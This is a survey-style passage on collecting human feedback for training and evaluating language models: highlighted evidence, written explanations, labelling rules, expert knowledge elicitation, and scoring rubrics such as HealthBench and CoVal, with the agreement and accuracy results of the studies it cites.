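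A highlight shows where the evidence is but not which label it supports. Two of the annotators sometimes highlighted overlapping text for opposite labels. For example, one marked a phrase beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as support for a positive verdict, while the other marked part of it as support for a negative one.

DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement word by word with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

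κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's correction for chance matters because annotators leave most words unmarked and so agree on many of them by default. If two people agree on 90 per cent of words and chance alone would produce 80 per cent, kappa is 0.5. Average kappa for six of the benchmark's datasets ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, which is substantial agreement. But for some datasets the researchers compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own, which raises kappa.

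### What highlighting costs

Highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four annotators in Zaidan and colleagues' study and more than quadrupled it for the fourth. Marking all the evidence in a long text takes much longer. Crowd workers spent an average of 21 minutes on each Wikipedia text for DeYoung and colleagues, who had underestimated the time and so set the pay too low. Medical professionals spent 31 minutes on each trial report, at a cost of about 13 dollars per report.

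Marking evidence can also take very little extra time. For *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues collected about 10,000 judgments of web pages from crowd workers. Some workers only rated a page's relevance, while others also pasted in two or three sentences that supported their rating. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with the passage and 27 without. These workers had chosen to continue, so newcomers may be slower.

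Requiring a passage also made the ratings more accurate, even when the researchers ignored the passages. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that the requirement makes people think more carefully and discourages cheating, since finding a plausible passage for a random rating takes about as much effort as doing the task honestly. The comparison doesn't show which effect was responsible. Either way, a developer can get more accurate ratings by asking for evidence, even without training a model on it.

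When a second worker checked the first one's rating against the passage and corrected it if necessary, accuracy improved again for the same number of workers and the same cost. The researchers also improved the combined ratings by discarding any rating whose passage overlapped little with those other workers had chosen for the same page.

### Training a classifier with contrast examples

Zaidan and colleagues developed an early method for training a model on highlights. Their classifier, a support vector machine, gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review, adjusting for the review's length. If the total is above zero, it classifies the review as positive.

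To use a highlight, the researchers made a copy of the review without the highlighted phrase, which they called a contrast example. The classifier should be less confident about the copy, because it lacks some of the evidence. If x is the original review, v the copy, w the list of weights, and y the correct label (+1 for positive, −1 for negative), training adds the constraint

y(w·x − w·v) ≥ μ

where μ is the required margin. Suppose μ is 0.3 and a positive review scores 1.2. After the researchers delete "the romance was enchanting", the copy should score at most 0.9. If it still scores 1.1, training increases the weights of the deleted words. The full method allows some violations at a cost, because annotators make mistakes.

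With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent, eliminating about a third of the errors. Highlighting only half the reviews achieved most of that gain, with accuracy of 91.7 per cent. But one of the researchers had supplied all these highlights, and untrained workers might have done worse.

This annotator knew each review's correct label before she started, so her highlights were reasons for that label rather than for her own judgment. She didn't have to mark all the evidence, because the constraint makes the classifier give weight to the highlighted words but still lets it use the rest. The rest was useful, since a classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases removed.

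### Turning disliked passages into preferences

Contrast examples depend on a correct label, so developers need another way to use highlights of chatbot answers. Jason Eisner, one of the researchers behind the contrast examples, helped develop one, described in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, December 2025). A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered difficult questions about documents such as news stories and restaurant reviews. Four annotators highlighted the passages they liked or disliked in its answers, ticked reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy", and chose the better answer in each pair.

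The dataset covers 277 answers, with 1,303 disliked passages and only 145 liked ones. The researchers turned it into training data in three steps:

1. The model that wrote an answer receives it again with the annotator's highlights and reasons, and the source document. It rewrites the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right.
2. Each rewrite produces a new version of the whole answer. The researchers pair it with the version before and treat the newer one as preferred, so an answer with four disliked passages yields four pairs.
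3. The model first learns to imitate the final versions and then trains on the pairs.

Direct preference optimization sometimes failed catastrophically here because the two answers in a pair were so similar, so the researchers used a variant designed for small differences.

Human judges then compared the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. The model trained on stepwise rewrites scored 1634, and the one trained on plain preferences between two answers scored 1465. This 169-point gap means that judges should prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 73 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is wide, from 4 to 247 points, but an automated judge using more prompts found a larger gap.

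Highlighting and giving reasons added only 9 per cent to the annotation time, which rose from 419 to 455 seconds per pair of answers. Annotators already had to read two long answers carefully to choose between them.

The stepwise method produced more training pairs than plain preferences, but this explains little of the gain. When the researchers cut the number of stepwise pairs to 277, the model still scored 1620. Pairing each original answer directly with its final version gave a score of 1612. Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing an answer with an improved version of itself instead of with another random answer.

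It is less clear how much of that improvement depended on people, because the researchers didn't test a model that rewrote its answers without human feedback, or one that saw the highlights but not the reasons. Annotators showed moderate agreement on which answer was better, but almost none on the exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators didn't have to mark every fault, and might have accepted one another's complaints if asked. Since each rewrite follows one person's feedback, the method can use highlights that would be too inconsistent to serve as an answer key.

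### Measuring whether a highlight contains the evidence

Researchers also check models' explanations against human highlights. A model's highlights can match a person's without showing which words the model used. DeYoung and colleagues therefore proposed two further measures, based on how the model's prediction changes when it sees only part of the text. They adapted these from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), which also requires highlights to be compact, because otherwise highlighting the entire text would count as a good explanation.

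Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label after reading the full text x, and let r be the highlighted part. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model's confidence drops when the highlighted words are removed. Low sufficiency means that the model makes nearly the same prediction from the highlighted words alone, so a low score is better, despite the name.

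An annotator told to mark the most important word can get a poor comprehensiveness score for a correct highlight. For example, a model might give the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and the ending is a delight" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an annotator might highlight "superb". If that word alone gives a probability of 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05, which is good. If the review without it still gives 0.80 because "a delight" remains, comprehensiveness is only 0.10. If the annotator highlights both expressions and the probability without them falls to 0.25, comprehensiveness rises to 0.65.

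Developers can also manipulate both measures. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen highlights from 0.05 to 0.65 on the medical trial reports without changing the model's score on the task.

### Why human highlights are not ground truth

Carton and colleagues applied the two measures to human highlights in six datasets, reversing the sufficiency scale so that 1 is the best score on both. They tested several models, and the language model RoBERTa was the most accurate. With RoBERTa, the highlights' average comprehensiveness was only between 0.3 and 0.5. Their sufficiency was lower with RoBERTa than with much simpler models in five of the six datasets, so the same highlights can score worse with a more accurate model.

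Some low scores came from annotators' mistakes. In the example about *No Way Out*, the annotator didn't highlight the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In an abusive comment, an annotator marked only one of two insults, and comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the model could still make the same prediction from the other.

In other cases the model was at fault. One annotator correctly marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction between two descriptions of a man on a couch, but sufficiency was only 0.002 because the model hadn't learned that the words conflict. A harmless comment with no highlights scored 0.971 because the model predicted "no attack" even for a blank text. Carton and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how much a highlight improves on a blank text. By that measure, the highlights for harmless comments were barely more informative than a blank text.

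Human highlights can still help a model make correct predictions. On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate in at least one test when it read only the highlighted text than when it read the full text. New texts wouldn't come with human highlights, so a developer would first have to train a model to highlight as people do.

Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers can't simply treat human highlights as a gold standard. Another difficulty is that the instructions given to annotators can change which method matches their highlights best. Chiang and Lee compared five methods for finding the words that matter to a model, using the same model and reviews but highlights made under different instructions. When annotators used the removal test, integrated gradients matched their highlights best, with a kappa of 0.47. When annotators highlighted the "parts" that were "critical for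 predicting" the label, the kappa for integrated gradients fell to 0.35 and two other methods did better.

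## Asking people to write why an answer is right

A highlight shows which words matter but not how they lead to the label. To capture that link, researchers ask annotators to write a sentence or two of explanation. Two early datasets of this kind, e-SNLI and CoS-E, included checks against careless work, but many poor explanations got through.

### Collecting the explanations

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to an existing dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair consists of a premise and a hypothesis, and its label records whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Crowd workers saw both sentences and the correct label, and had to explain why the label was right.

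The form made workers highlight words before writing an explanation. For a contradiction they had to mark at least one word in each sentence, and for an entailment at least one in the premise. For a neutral pair they could mark words only in the hypothesis, because it adds something the premise doesn't establish. The explanation then had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words and include some other words to link them. The form rejected explanations of fewer than three words and copies of either sentence. One worker explained why an adult with a stick can't be "empty-handed" by writing "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

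Many workers wrote a formula such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". The researchers listed these formulas, searched for explanations that differed from one by only a few characters, and had workers redo the 11 per cent that matched.

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, used a similar procedure to build CoS-E from multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Workers saw the correct option and answered "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" They had to highlight part of the question and write at least four words. The researchers later replaced explanations stating that an option was the only correct or obvious one. One of the better explanations justifies "have fun" as the answer to what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends: "Usually a hamburger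 with friends indicates a good time."

### Repetition and invented links

Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of the explanations they had collected by hand and gave partial credit to incomplete ones. The error rate was 9.6 per cent overall but 19.6 per cent for entailment pairs. In many of these pairs the hypothesis is almost a shortened copy of the premise, so workers had little to explain.

Tan reproduces two failures of this kind. In one, the premise is "Men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival" and the hypothesis is "Men are attending a festival." The worker's explanation, "The men are attending the festival", differs from the hypothesis only in its articles.

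In the other, the premise describes several bikers on a stone road with spectators watching, and the hypothesis is that the bikers are on a stone road. The worker wrote that the spectators' presence "implies there is a bike competition". Spectators can gather without a competition, and a competition wouldn't show that the road was made of stone. The premise already states the hypothesis, so the worker may have invented a link because the form required new words.

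Stricter filters don't necessarily help. *NILE* (2020), a later project that trained models on e-SNLI, dropped every explanation that contained the whole premise or the whole hypothesis, which left about 532,000 training examples. That rule would have kept both the festival and the competition explanations.

CoS-E has similar problems. One question asks what a child who wants to play would likely want, and the explanation for the answer "play tag" is "A child to play tag". The correct answer appears in 58 per cent of the explanations. Some workers only ruled out the wrong options, which Rajani and colleagues take as a sign that even people find many of the questions hard to reason about. Other people who saw an explanation and the options, but not the question, chose the correct answer only 52 per cent of the time.

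### Missing steps

Even careful explanations leave out steps, as the one about Puff Daddy's album did. Tan notes that in a very simple case, people may just repeat the hypothesis. The missing step in the festival example is that a gay pride festival is a festival, which any reader can supply.

An omission matters when the missing step decides the label. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which explains equally well why "A woman is in the park" entails that a person is in the park and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

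They found such ambiguity rare in their data. A model that read only the explanation predicted the label correctly 96.8 per cent of the time. However, the workers' phrasing often gave the label away. For example, "just because" suggests a neutral pair, and "implies" suggests entailment. The model's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the explanations were good.

How much a worker can leave out also depends on the label. One conflict is enough to make two sentences contradictory, so the worker only has to describe one. Entailment requires every part of the hypothesis to follow from the premise. For example, if the premise describes three young men in hoods facing a camera, and the hypothesis is that three people wearing hoods are posing for a picture, explaining that young men are people covers only part of the hypothesis. The researchers gave a similar explanation a third of a mark. They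 accepted one reason for neutral and contradictory pairs but asked for all the reasons for entailment. Workers had an incentive to keep their answers short and often gave only one.

### Different reasons for the same label

Two people can also give different explanations that are both good. *LiTEx* (2025) describes an example from e-SNLI in which two workers highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top" to justify the same label. One wrote that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other wrote that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

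To measure how common this is, the researchers sorted the explanations for 1,002 sentence pairs, three per pair, into eight categories. Six cover reasoning from the text, such as word meaning, sentence structure, logical conflict, or the fact that something isn't mentioned. The other two cover knowledge from outside the text, either plain facts ("fire is hot") or social norms and typical causes. In 61 per cent of the pairs, the explanations fell into more than one category even though the label was the same. The share was highest for entailment, at 78 per cent.

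A second annotator applied the scheme to a separate sample and mostly agreed with the first, with a kappa of 0.86. But some categories are similar. "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" counts as logical conflict, while "Tall and short are not the same" counts as word meaning. The 61 per cent therefore includes some differences that are closer to phrasing than to reasoning.

The e-SNLI workers were also explaining labels that other people had chosen. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the same categories to two datasets, VariErr and LiveNLI, in which annotators explained their own labels. They compared four annotators in each. When all four chose the same label, two annotators' explanations fell into the same category 76 per cent of the time in VariErr and 62 per cent in LiveNLI. When the four used three different labels, the figures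 were still 50 and 54 per cent.

Annotators often chose the same label for different kinds of reason. When they gave the same kind of reason, they usually agreed on the label, partly because some kinds of reason almost determine it. For example, if two annotators both write that the premise doesn't mention something, they will probably both choose "neutral".

In one of the exceptions, the premise describes an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in running an agency, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. One annotator chose "neutral" because the text gives no information about how plausible they were. Another chose "contradiction" and explained, "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." That is a reason for "neutral", so the second annotator had probably misunderstood the label. A third also chose "contradiction" but argued that an author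 who offers supporting evidence is unlikely to have unrealistic hunches. Only the explanations suggest that one vote for "contradiction" is a mistake and the other a defensible reading.

### Noise or information

Some of the variation comes from consistent differences between people. The four LiveNLI annotators explained largely the same items, but one relied on norms and typical causes in 54 per cent of explanations and another in 16 per cent.

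Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether a program could recognise the four VariErr annotators from their work. They turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Explanations of the same sentence pair have similar embeddings whoever writes them, so the researchers removed the influence of the pair. If q is the embedding of the sentence pair and r that of the annotator's label and explanation, both scaled to length 1, then

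r′ = r − (r · q)q

is what remains of r after subtracting the part that points in the same direction as q.

A classifier given a single explanation and its label identified the annotator about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Given the average of 50 annotations by the same person, it was right 96 per cent of the time. A simpler classifier that used only surface features, such as length and the frequency of negations, was right 50 per cent of the time on single explanations. Much of what identifies an annotator may therefore be writing habits rather than a way of reasoning.

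The variation is therefore not random, but a developer can't treat all of it as information about the task, because an explanation may reflect one of several good reasons, the annotator's habits, or a mistake. To separate mistakes from real alternatives, VariErr collected 7,732 human judgments of whether the explanations were valid. Chen and colleagues instead trained models to imitate particular annotators. For each sentence pair, they treated the target annotator's explanation as preferred and another annotator's as rejected, even though both could be valid. This made the imitations easier to recognise, which is useful for simulating a group of annotators but doesn't show whose reasons are better.

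Good explanations vary too much for any single one to serve as an answer key. Camburu and colleagues compared explanations using BLEU, which scores texts by the word sequences they share. One worker's explanations scored 22.5 against those of two others, and a trained model's scored 22.4. But when the researchers read a sample of the model's explanations for pairs it had labelled correctly, only 35 per cent were right. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes that researchers who use e-SNLI for evaluation therefore compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

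### Effects on accuracy

Camburu and colleagues had good reason to expect explanations to improve training, because a model that learns to explain should have to rely less on accidental patterns in the data. Models can often guess the labels in this dataset from such patterns. For example, the word "sleeping" appears mostly in contradictions. A model that saw only the hypothesis gave the correct label for 66 of 100 test pairs, but a similar model trained to write explanations from the hypothesis alone wrote a correct explanation for only about 7 of 100.

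Training on the explanations left label accuracy almost unchanged, at 83.96 per cent compared with 84.01 without them. Other models wrote the explanation first and then chose a label from the explanation alone. The best of these wrote correct explanations 64 per cent of the time, but its label accuracy was lower, at 81.7 per cent.

Rajani and colleagues had more success with CoS-E. Training with human explanations raised accuracy from 63.8 to 65.5 per cent, even though the model had no explanations during testing. When a second model, trained on the human explanations, generated new ones for both training and testing, accuracy reached 72.6 per cent. On a harder version of the questions, with five options instead of three, human explanations raised accuracy from 56.7 to 58.2 per cent, but the generated ones lowered it to 55.7 per cent.

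These experiments used models far weaker than current ones. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The training data contained about 250,000 explanations in Chinese, covering 11 kinds of language task. A commercial language model that was given the correct labels wrote the explanations, and people revised some of them.

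Most ways of using the explanations produced worse models than training on labels alone. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 88.5 per cent accuracy across five tasks when trained only on labels. Putting the explanation after the label in the training text lowered this to 84.4 per cent, and putting it before the label lowered it to 80.0 per cent.

Shi and colleagues blame the length of the explanations. Training normally averages the error over all tokens, the words or word pieces that a model processes. If a label has 2 tokens and its explanation has 98, the label contributes only 2 per cent of that average. The researchers therefore calculated two averages and added them:

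total loss = average loss on label tokens + average loss on explanation tokens

This was the only method that consistently did better than labels alone, but it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy only to 88.8 per cent. The smallest model gained more, from 73.4 to 77.0 per cent. Small models also gained more on kinds of task they hadn't trained on. For example, the smallest model's accuracy on a reading comprehension task was 39 per cent with explanations and 28 per cent with labels alone. Explanations can evidently contain something useful that labels don't, but these results don't show that people need to write them.

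Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, compared human and model-written explanations. They put a few solved examples, each with an explanation, in the prompt rather than training the models. They tested four models on six benchmarks, two of which, including e-SNLI, had human explanations. Adding explanations often improved accuracy on classification tasks. Explanations written by a separate language model often helped most, and were competitive with the human ones where both existed. Results on mathematics were mixed.

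Like the e-SNLI workers, the separate model had the correct answer when it wrote its explanation. For familiar tasks with known answers, paying people to write such explanations now seems hard to justify. But the e-SNLI workers wrote quickly and many of their explanations are poor, so the result doesn't show how models would compare with experts who took their time.

### Rewriting an explanation until it works

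Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *FLEx*, asked people for far fewer explanations and tested each one. Their method corrects a model's recurring mistakes without retraining it:

1. The model answers a set of training questions, and a program groups its wrong answers by similarity.
2. An annotator reads a typical mistake from each group and explains what went wrong.
3. The model sees the question, its wrong answer and the explanation, and tries again. If it still fails, the annotator rewrites the explanation. After several failures, the annotator moves on to a similar mistake.
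4. Another language model condenses the successful explanations into a short set of instructions, which the researchers add to every new prompt.

The check in the third step requires that

S(M(x, r, f), y) = 1

where x is the question, r the wrong response, f the explanation and y the correct answer. M is the model, and S is 1 if its new response is correct and 0 if not.

Between 4 and 11 explanations were enough for each model and benchmark. The researchers tested 11 models on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect (CounterBench), school mathematics (GSM8K), and instructions about how to write out reasoning (ReasonIF). They also tried summaries of unchecked explanations written by GPT-4o mini, and summaries of correct solutions without explanations. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with asking the model to reason step by step.

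| Source of the summary | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked human explanations | +8.7 | +1.5 | +11.8 |
| Unchecked model explanations | −2.5 | −8.3 | −0.5 |
| Correct solutions only | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.3 |

Avsian and colleagues conclude that the explanations are useful because they were checked. The table doesn't quite show this, because the first two rows differ in who wrote the explanations as well as in whether anyone checked them. Testing unchecked human explanations, or model explanations that had passed the same check, would separate the two effects. The third row is more informative, because it suggests that the summaries didn't work simply by passing on correct solutions.

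The check shows that an explanation leads one model to the right answer on one question, but not that the explanation is true. It is especially weak for yes-or-no questions, where an annotator might pass it by writing only that the first answer was wrong.

One of the published examples shows the difference. In a CounterBench question, an invented event called Blorn causes another called Fizo, and either can start a chain of events that ends in Jext. The question is whether Jext would still occur without Fizo, and the correct answer is yes, because Blorn is enough. The model reasoned that Jext "would still occur" but then answered no. The annotator explained that the model had wrongly treated Fizo as either necessary or unavoidable. The model had treated Fizo as unavoidable, but that mistake supports answering yes. The explanation passed even though it doesn't mention the actual error, which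 was that the answer contradicted the model's own reasoning.

The check is stronger when the answer is a number, because a vague complaint is much less likely than a specific explanation to lead the model to the right one. In a GSM8K question, 88 dogs are in a park, 12 are running, half of "them" are playing with toys and a fourth are barking. The model took half and a fourth of the 12 running dogs and concluded that 67 were doing nothing. The annotator explained that "them" meant all 88 dogs, and the model then calculated 88 − 12 − 44 − 22 = 10.

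An explanation that corrects one answer may also fail to help with others. Putting the checked explanations into the prompt without summarising them lowered average accuracy on GSM8K and ReasonIF. The summaries were more general. Nine of ten summaries based on other models' mistakes improved the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model on CounterBench, though none helped it as much as the one based on its own.

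### Letting models write the reasoning

Developers once relied on people to write worked solutions too. GSM8K came with human-written solutions when it appeared in 2021. *STaR* (2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, introduced a method that needs only a few. The model sees these examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for many new questions. The researchers keep the reasoning that ends in the correct answer. For questions the model got wrong, they give it the correct answer and ask it to write reasoning that leads there, much as the e-SNLI workers did. They then train the model on both sets of reasoning and repeat the process.

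*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out that STaR's training questions need answers but no human-written reasoning. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that STaR's gains were comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger. It also describes a successor, V-STaR, which trains a second model to judge solutions, using the incorrect ones that STaR discards. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also selects reasoning by its final answer.

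Selecting reasoning by its outcome works only if the model already does better than chance. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2 was too weak to start learning this way, even on arithmetic. A lot of bad reasoning also survives the selection when a question has only two possible answers, as it did in the model critiques Wang and colleagues studied. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, adds that rewarding accuracy alone often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

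People must still supply the questions, along with correct answers or programs that check a model's answers. Their explanations are most valuable where no such check exists, such as when a chatbot comforts a grieving user, or where a model keeps making a mistake that someone can diagnose. Even then, a developer may not need the explanation in its original form. In FLEx, the models received the annotators' explanations as general instructions, such as one to treat "A or B" as two causes, each sufficient on its own. An annotator who understood the mistake well enough could have written that instruction directly.

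## Asking people to write rules and scoring criteria

A program or a model can apply one written rule to thousands of cases, and even crude rules have produced useful training data. But experts leave out much of what they know when they describe a procedure, and a model can meet every criterion on a list without doing what the people who wrote the list wanted.

### Turning sentences into labelling rules

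*Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) describes Babble Labble, an early system for collecting rules. Annotators labelled a sentence and gave their reason in ordinary English. In one task, they judged whether a sentence presents two people as married, the same question as in Tan's example of a procedure. A typical explanation was "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2."

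The system used these explanations in four steps:

1. A parser with about 200 templates turned each explanation into candidate rules, which are small programs that answer "yes", "no" or "don't know" for any sentence.
2. Filters discarded bad candidates. A rule had to give the correct label to the sentence its author was explaining. The filters also removed rules that gave every sentence the same label or duplicated another rule.
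3. The remaining rules voted on thousands of unlabelled sentences.
4. A classifier learned from the labels that the vote produced.

The filters could often resolve an ambiguous explanation. If an annotator writes that "his wife" is right before person 2, "right" could mean "immediately" or "on the right". The filters reject the second reading because "his wife" is to the left of person 2 in the sentence the annotator was explaining.

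The vote gave more weight to reliable rules. The system had no correct labels for these sentences, so it estimated each rule's accuracy from how often the rule conflicted with others. Suppose a rule with 90 per cent accuracy votes for "married" and two rules with 60 per cent accuracy vote against. If the rules make independent mistakes and both labels are equally likely beforehand, the odds of "married" are

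(0.9 / 0.1) / ((0.6 / 0.4) × (0.6 / 0.4)) = 9 / 2.25 = 4

or a probability of 80 per cent. A simple majority vote would have chosen "not married".

The researchers compared classifiers trained using 30 explanations with classifiers trained on ordinary labels. The table shows their F1 scores (out of 100), which combine the share of a classifier's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

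| Task | 30 explanations | 30 labels | Labels needed to match 30 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two people married? | 50.1 | 15.5 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Does a chemical cause a disease? | 42.3 | 32.1 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Does an enzyme affect a protein? | 47.3 | 39.3 | 150 to 300 |

Writing 30 explanations took as long as giving 60 labels, so the saving in time was only about half the saving in the number of inputs. The gain was largest for marriages, partly because only 8 per cent of the sentences described a couple, so 30 labelled sentences would contain two or three. Someone wrote the explanations for the disease task by translating existing computer rules into English, and annotators might not have written such good ones. With enough labels, ordinary training did better in all three tasks.

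### Why imperfect rules were enough

Most of the rules the parser produced were wrong. In the marriage task, only 10 per cent of its 156 candidate rules expressed what the annotator meant. The filters left 19 rules, of which 84 per cent were correct. Without the filters, the average F1 score across the three tasks fell from 46.6 to 31.2. When the researchers replaced the parser's output with perfect translations they had written by hand, the score rose only from 46.6 to 46.8.

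A badly misread rule seldom passes all the filters, one of which checks that the rule correctly labels the sentence it was written for. The misread rules that did pass were often close to the intended ones. For example, one annotator meant words that start with "improve", but the parser looked for "improv" anywhere in the preceding text. Both rules were 84.6 per cent accurate.

The annotators' own rules could also be improved. When Hancock and colleagues changed one element of a correctly parsed rule at a time, they found a more accurate version in 57 per cent of cases. One annotator picked a good clue, the word "husband", but wrote that two people are married if it comes right before the first person's name. That rule was 13.6 per cent accurate, and checking before the second person's name instead raised its accuracy to 66.2 per cent.

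The final classifier could compensate for some of these faults by learning clues nobody had mentioned. In the disease task, it gave high weight to the phrase "could produce a" between the chemical and the disease. On average, it scored 4.3 points higher than the rules' vote alone.

Babble Labble suits tasks where unlabelled examples are plentiful and the right label can be inferred from words in particular positions. No rule about word positions could determine whether an answer comforts a grieving user or gives safe medical advice.

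### What experts leave out

Anyone can explain why "her husband" suggests a marriage. Experts find it harder to describe their skills, because with practice the steps blend together and become largely unconscious.

*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe a complex procedure. Surgeons who described it freely from memory unintentionally left out almost 70 per cent of the information a novice would need. Cognitive task analysis, a set of interviewing methods for recovering what experts omit, captured more of the surgeons' actions and decisions.

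*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compares experts' teaching with interviews of the same experts, which is useful because surgeons may differ in how well they explain things. Researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens the airway through the front of the neck, and then interviewed them to see how much additional knowledge emerged. Three people are too few for a precise estimate, but other work on medical training also suggests that experts may omit half or more of the steps and decision points.

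*A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists several ways to recover what experts omit. Interviewers can watch experts at work, ask them to think aloud, prompt their memory with specific questions, or review a critical incident with them. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends going through an operation step by step. At each step, the interviewer asks about missing information, examples of good and poor performance, and errors the surgeon has made or seen. The whole exercise typically involves more than 15 experts and takes three to six months.

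Few developers would spend that long on a set of annotation guidelines, but they can borrow the questions. Someone interviewing the grader who rejected ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin could ask which painkillers she would have accepted, when she would approve ibuprofen after all, and what mistakes she has seen colleagues make. Her answers could reveal other drugs she would reject on sight but hadn't thought to include in her rule.

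Babble Labble's annotators had a specific sentence in front of them, which also prompts memory. People should therefore omit less when they write criteria for one question at a time than when they write general guidelines from memory, though the surgical studies didn't test this.

### Rubrics from physicians

Developers now mostly collect procedures as rubrics, which language models apply. A criterion can be any sentence that a model can check, so it no longer has to fit a parser's templates.

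HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, has one of the largest collections of scoring criteria written by people. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging a chatbot's next reply in 5,000 health conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative number of points, and the grader marks it as met or not met. The score is the sum of the points for all criteria met, divided by the total positive points.

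*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) reproduces the physicians' criteria for grading replies to a message from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgical unit. A reply earns ten points for telling her that staff will arrange an urgent transfer if complications arise. It earns seven for advising her, if the umbilical cord comes out first, to raise her hips and not push the cord back. It loses ten for recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour could not perform on herself. Someone who knows no obstetrics can apply most of these criteria.

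OpenAI had physicians check its grader, the language model GPT-4.1. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), the published data from this check contain 60,896 physician grades of 29,511 responses. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.709 between the grader and the physicians. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5 at most. *MeditronFO* (2026) calculates a macro-F1 of 0.672 for physicians compared with one another. The grader therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves, though neither level of agreement is very high.

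The check also covers only 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations. Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation. These made up 85 per cent of the 41,180 criteria when *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench to evaluate Google's AI summaries of medical information. The grader's agreement with physicians on the shared criteria doesn't show how well it applies the others.

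Physicians can also disagree about whether a reply meets a given criterion. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians applied the same 911 criteria across 78 cases. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.51, and their scores for the same case differed by 0.235 on average, almost a quarter of full marks.

Changing the grader can matter just as much. OpenAI reported a HealthBench score of 53.0 per cent for its open model gpt-oss-120b, with GPT-4.1 as grader. *MeditronFO* reports 59.9 per cent for the same model with Gemma-4-31B as grader and 69.3 per cent with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation but stricter on those shared across conversations, so no single correction would make the scores comparable.

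### Criteria from the public

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI asked members of the public to write and rate criteria for questions such as whether a chatbot should take sides on universal basic income. No group has authority over such questions in the way that physicians have some authority over what counts as a good medical answer.

About 1,000 participants from 19 countries each saw up to 20 invented prompts on contested subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and then rated six ready-made criteria on a scale from −10 to 10. The sign showed whether an answer should do or avoid something, and the size showed how much the participant cared. Each rating is a self-reported weight, and people can often report weights accurately for features they have deliberately considered. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria,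 which nobody else saw.

Language models then removed unusable criteria, including comments such as "+1", unclear fragments, irrelevant remarks and contradictions such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". This left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, or around 15 per prompt.

Many of the remaining criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants favoured leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, but also explaining the relevant Islamic context. For a prompt from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued, participants wanted the answer to state a clear moral objection but also to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone.

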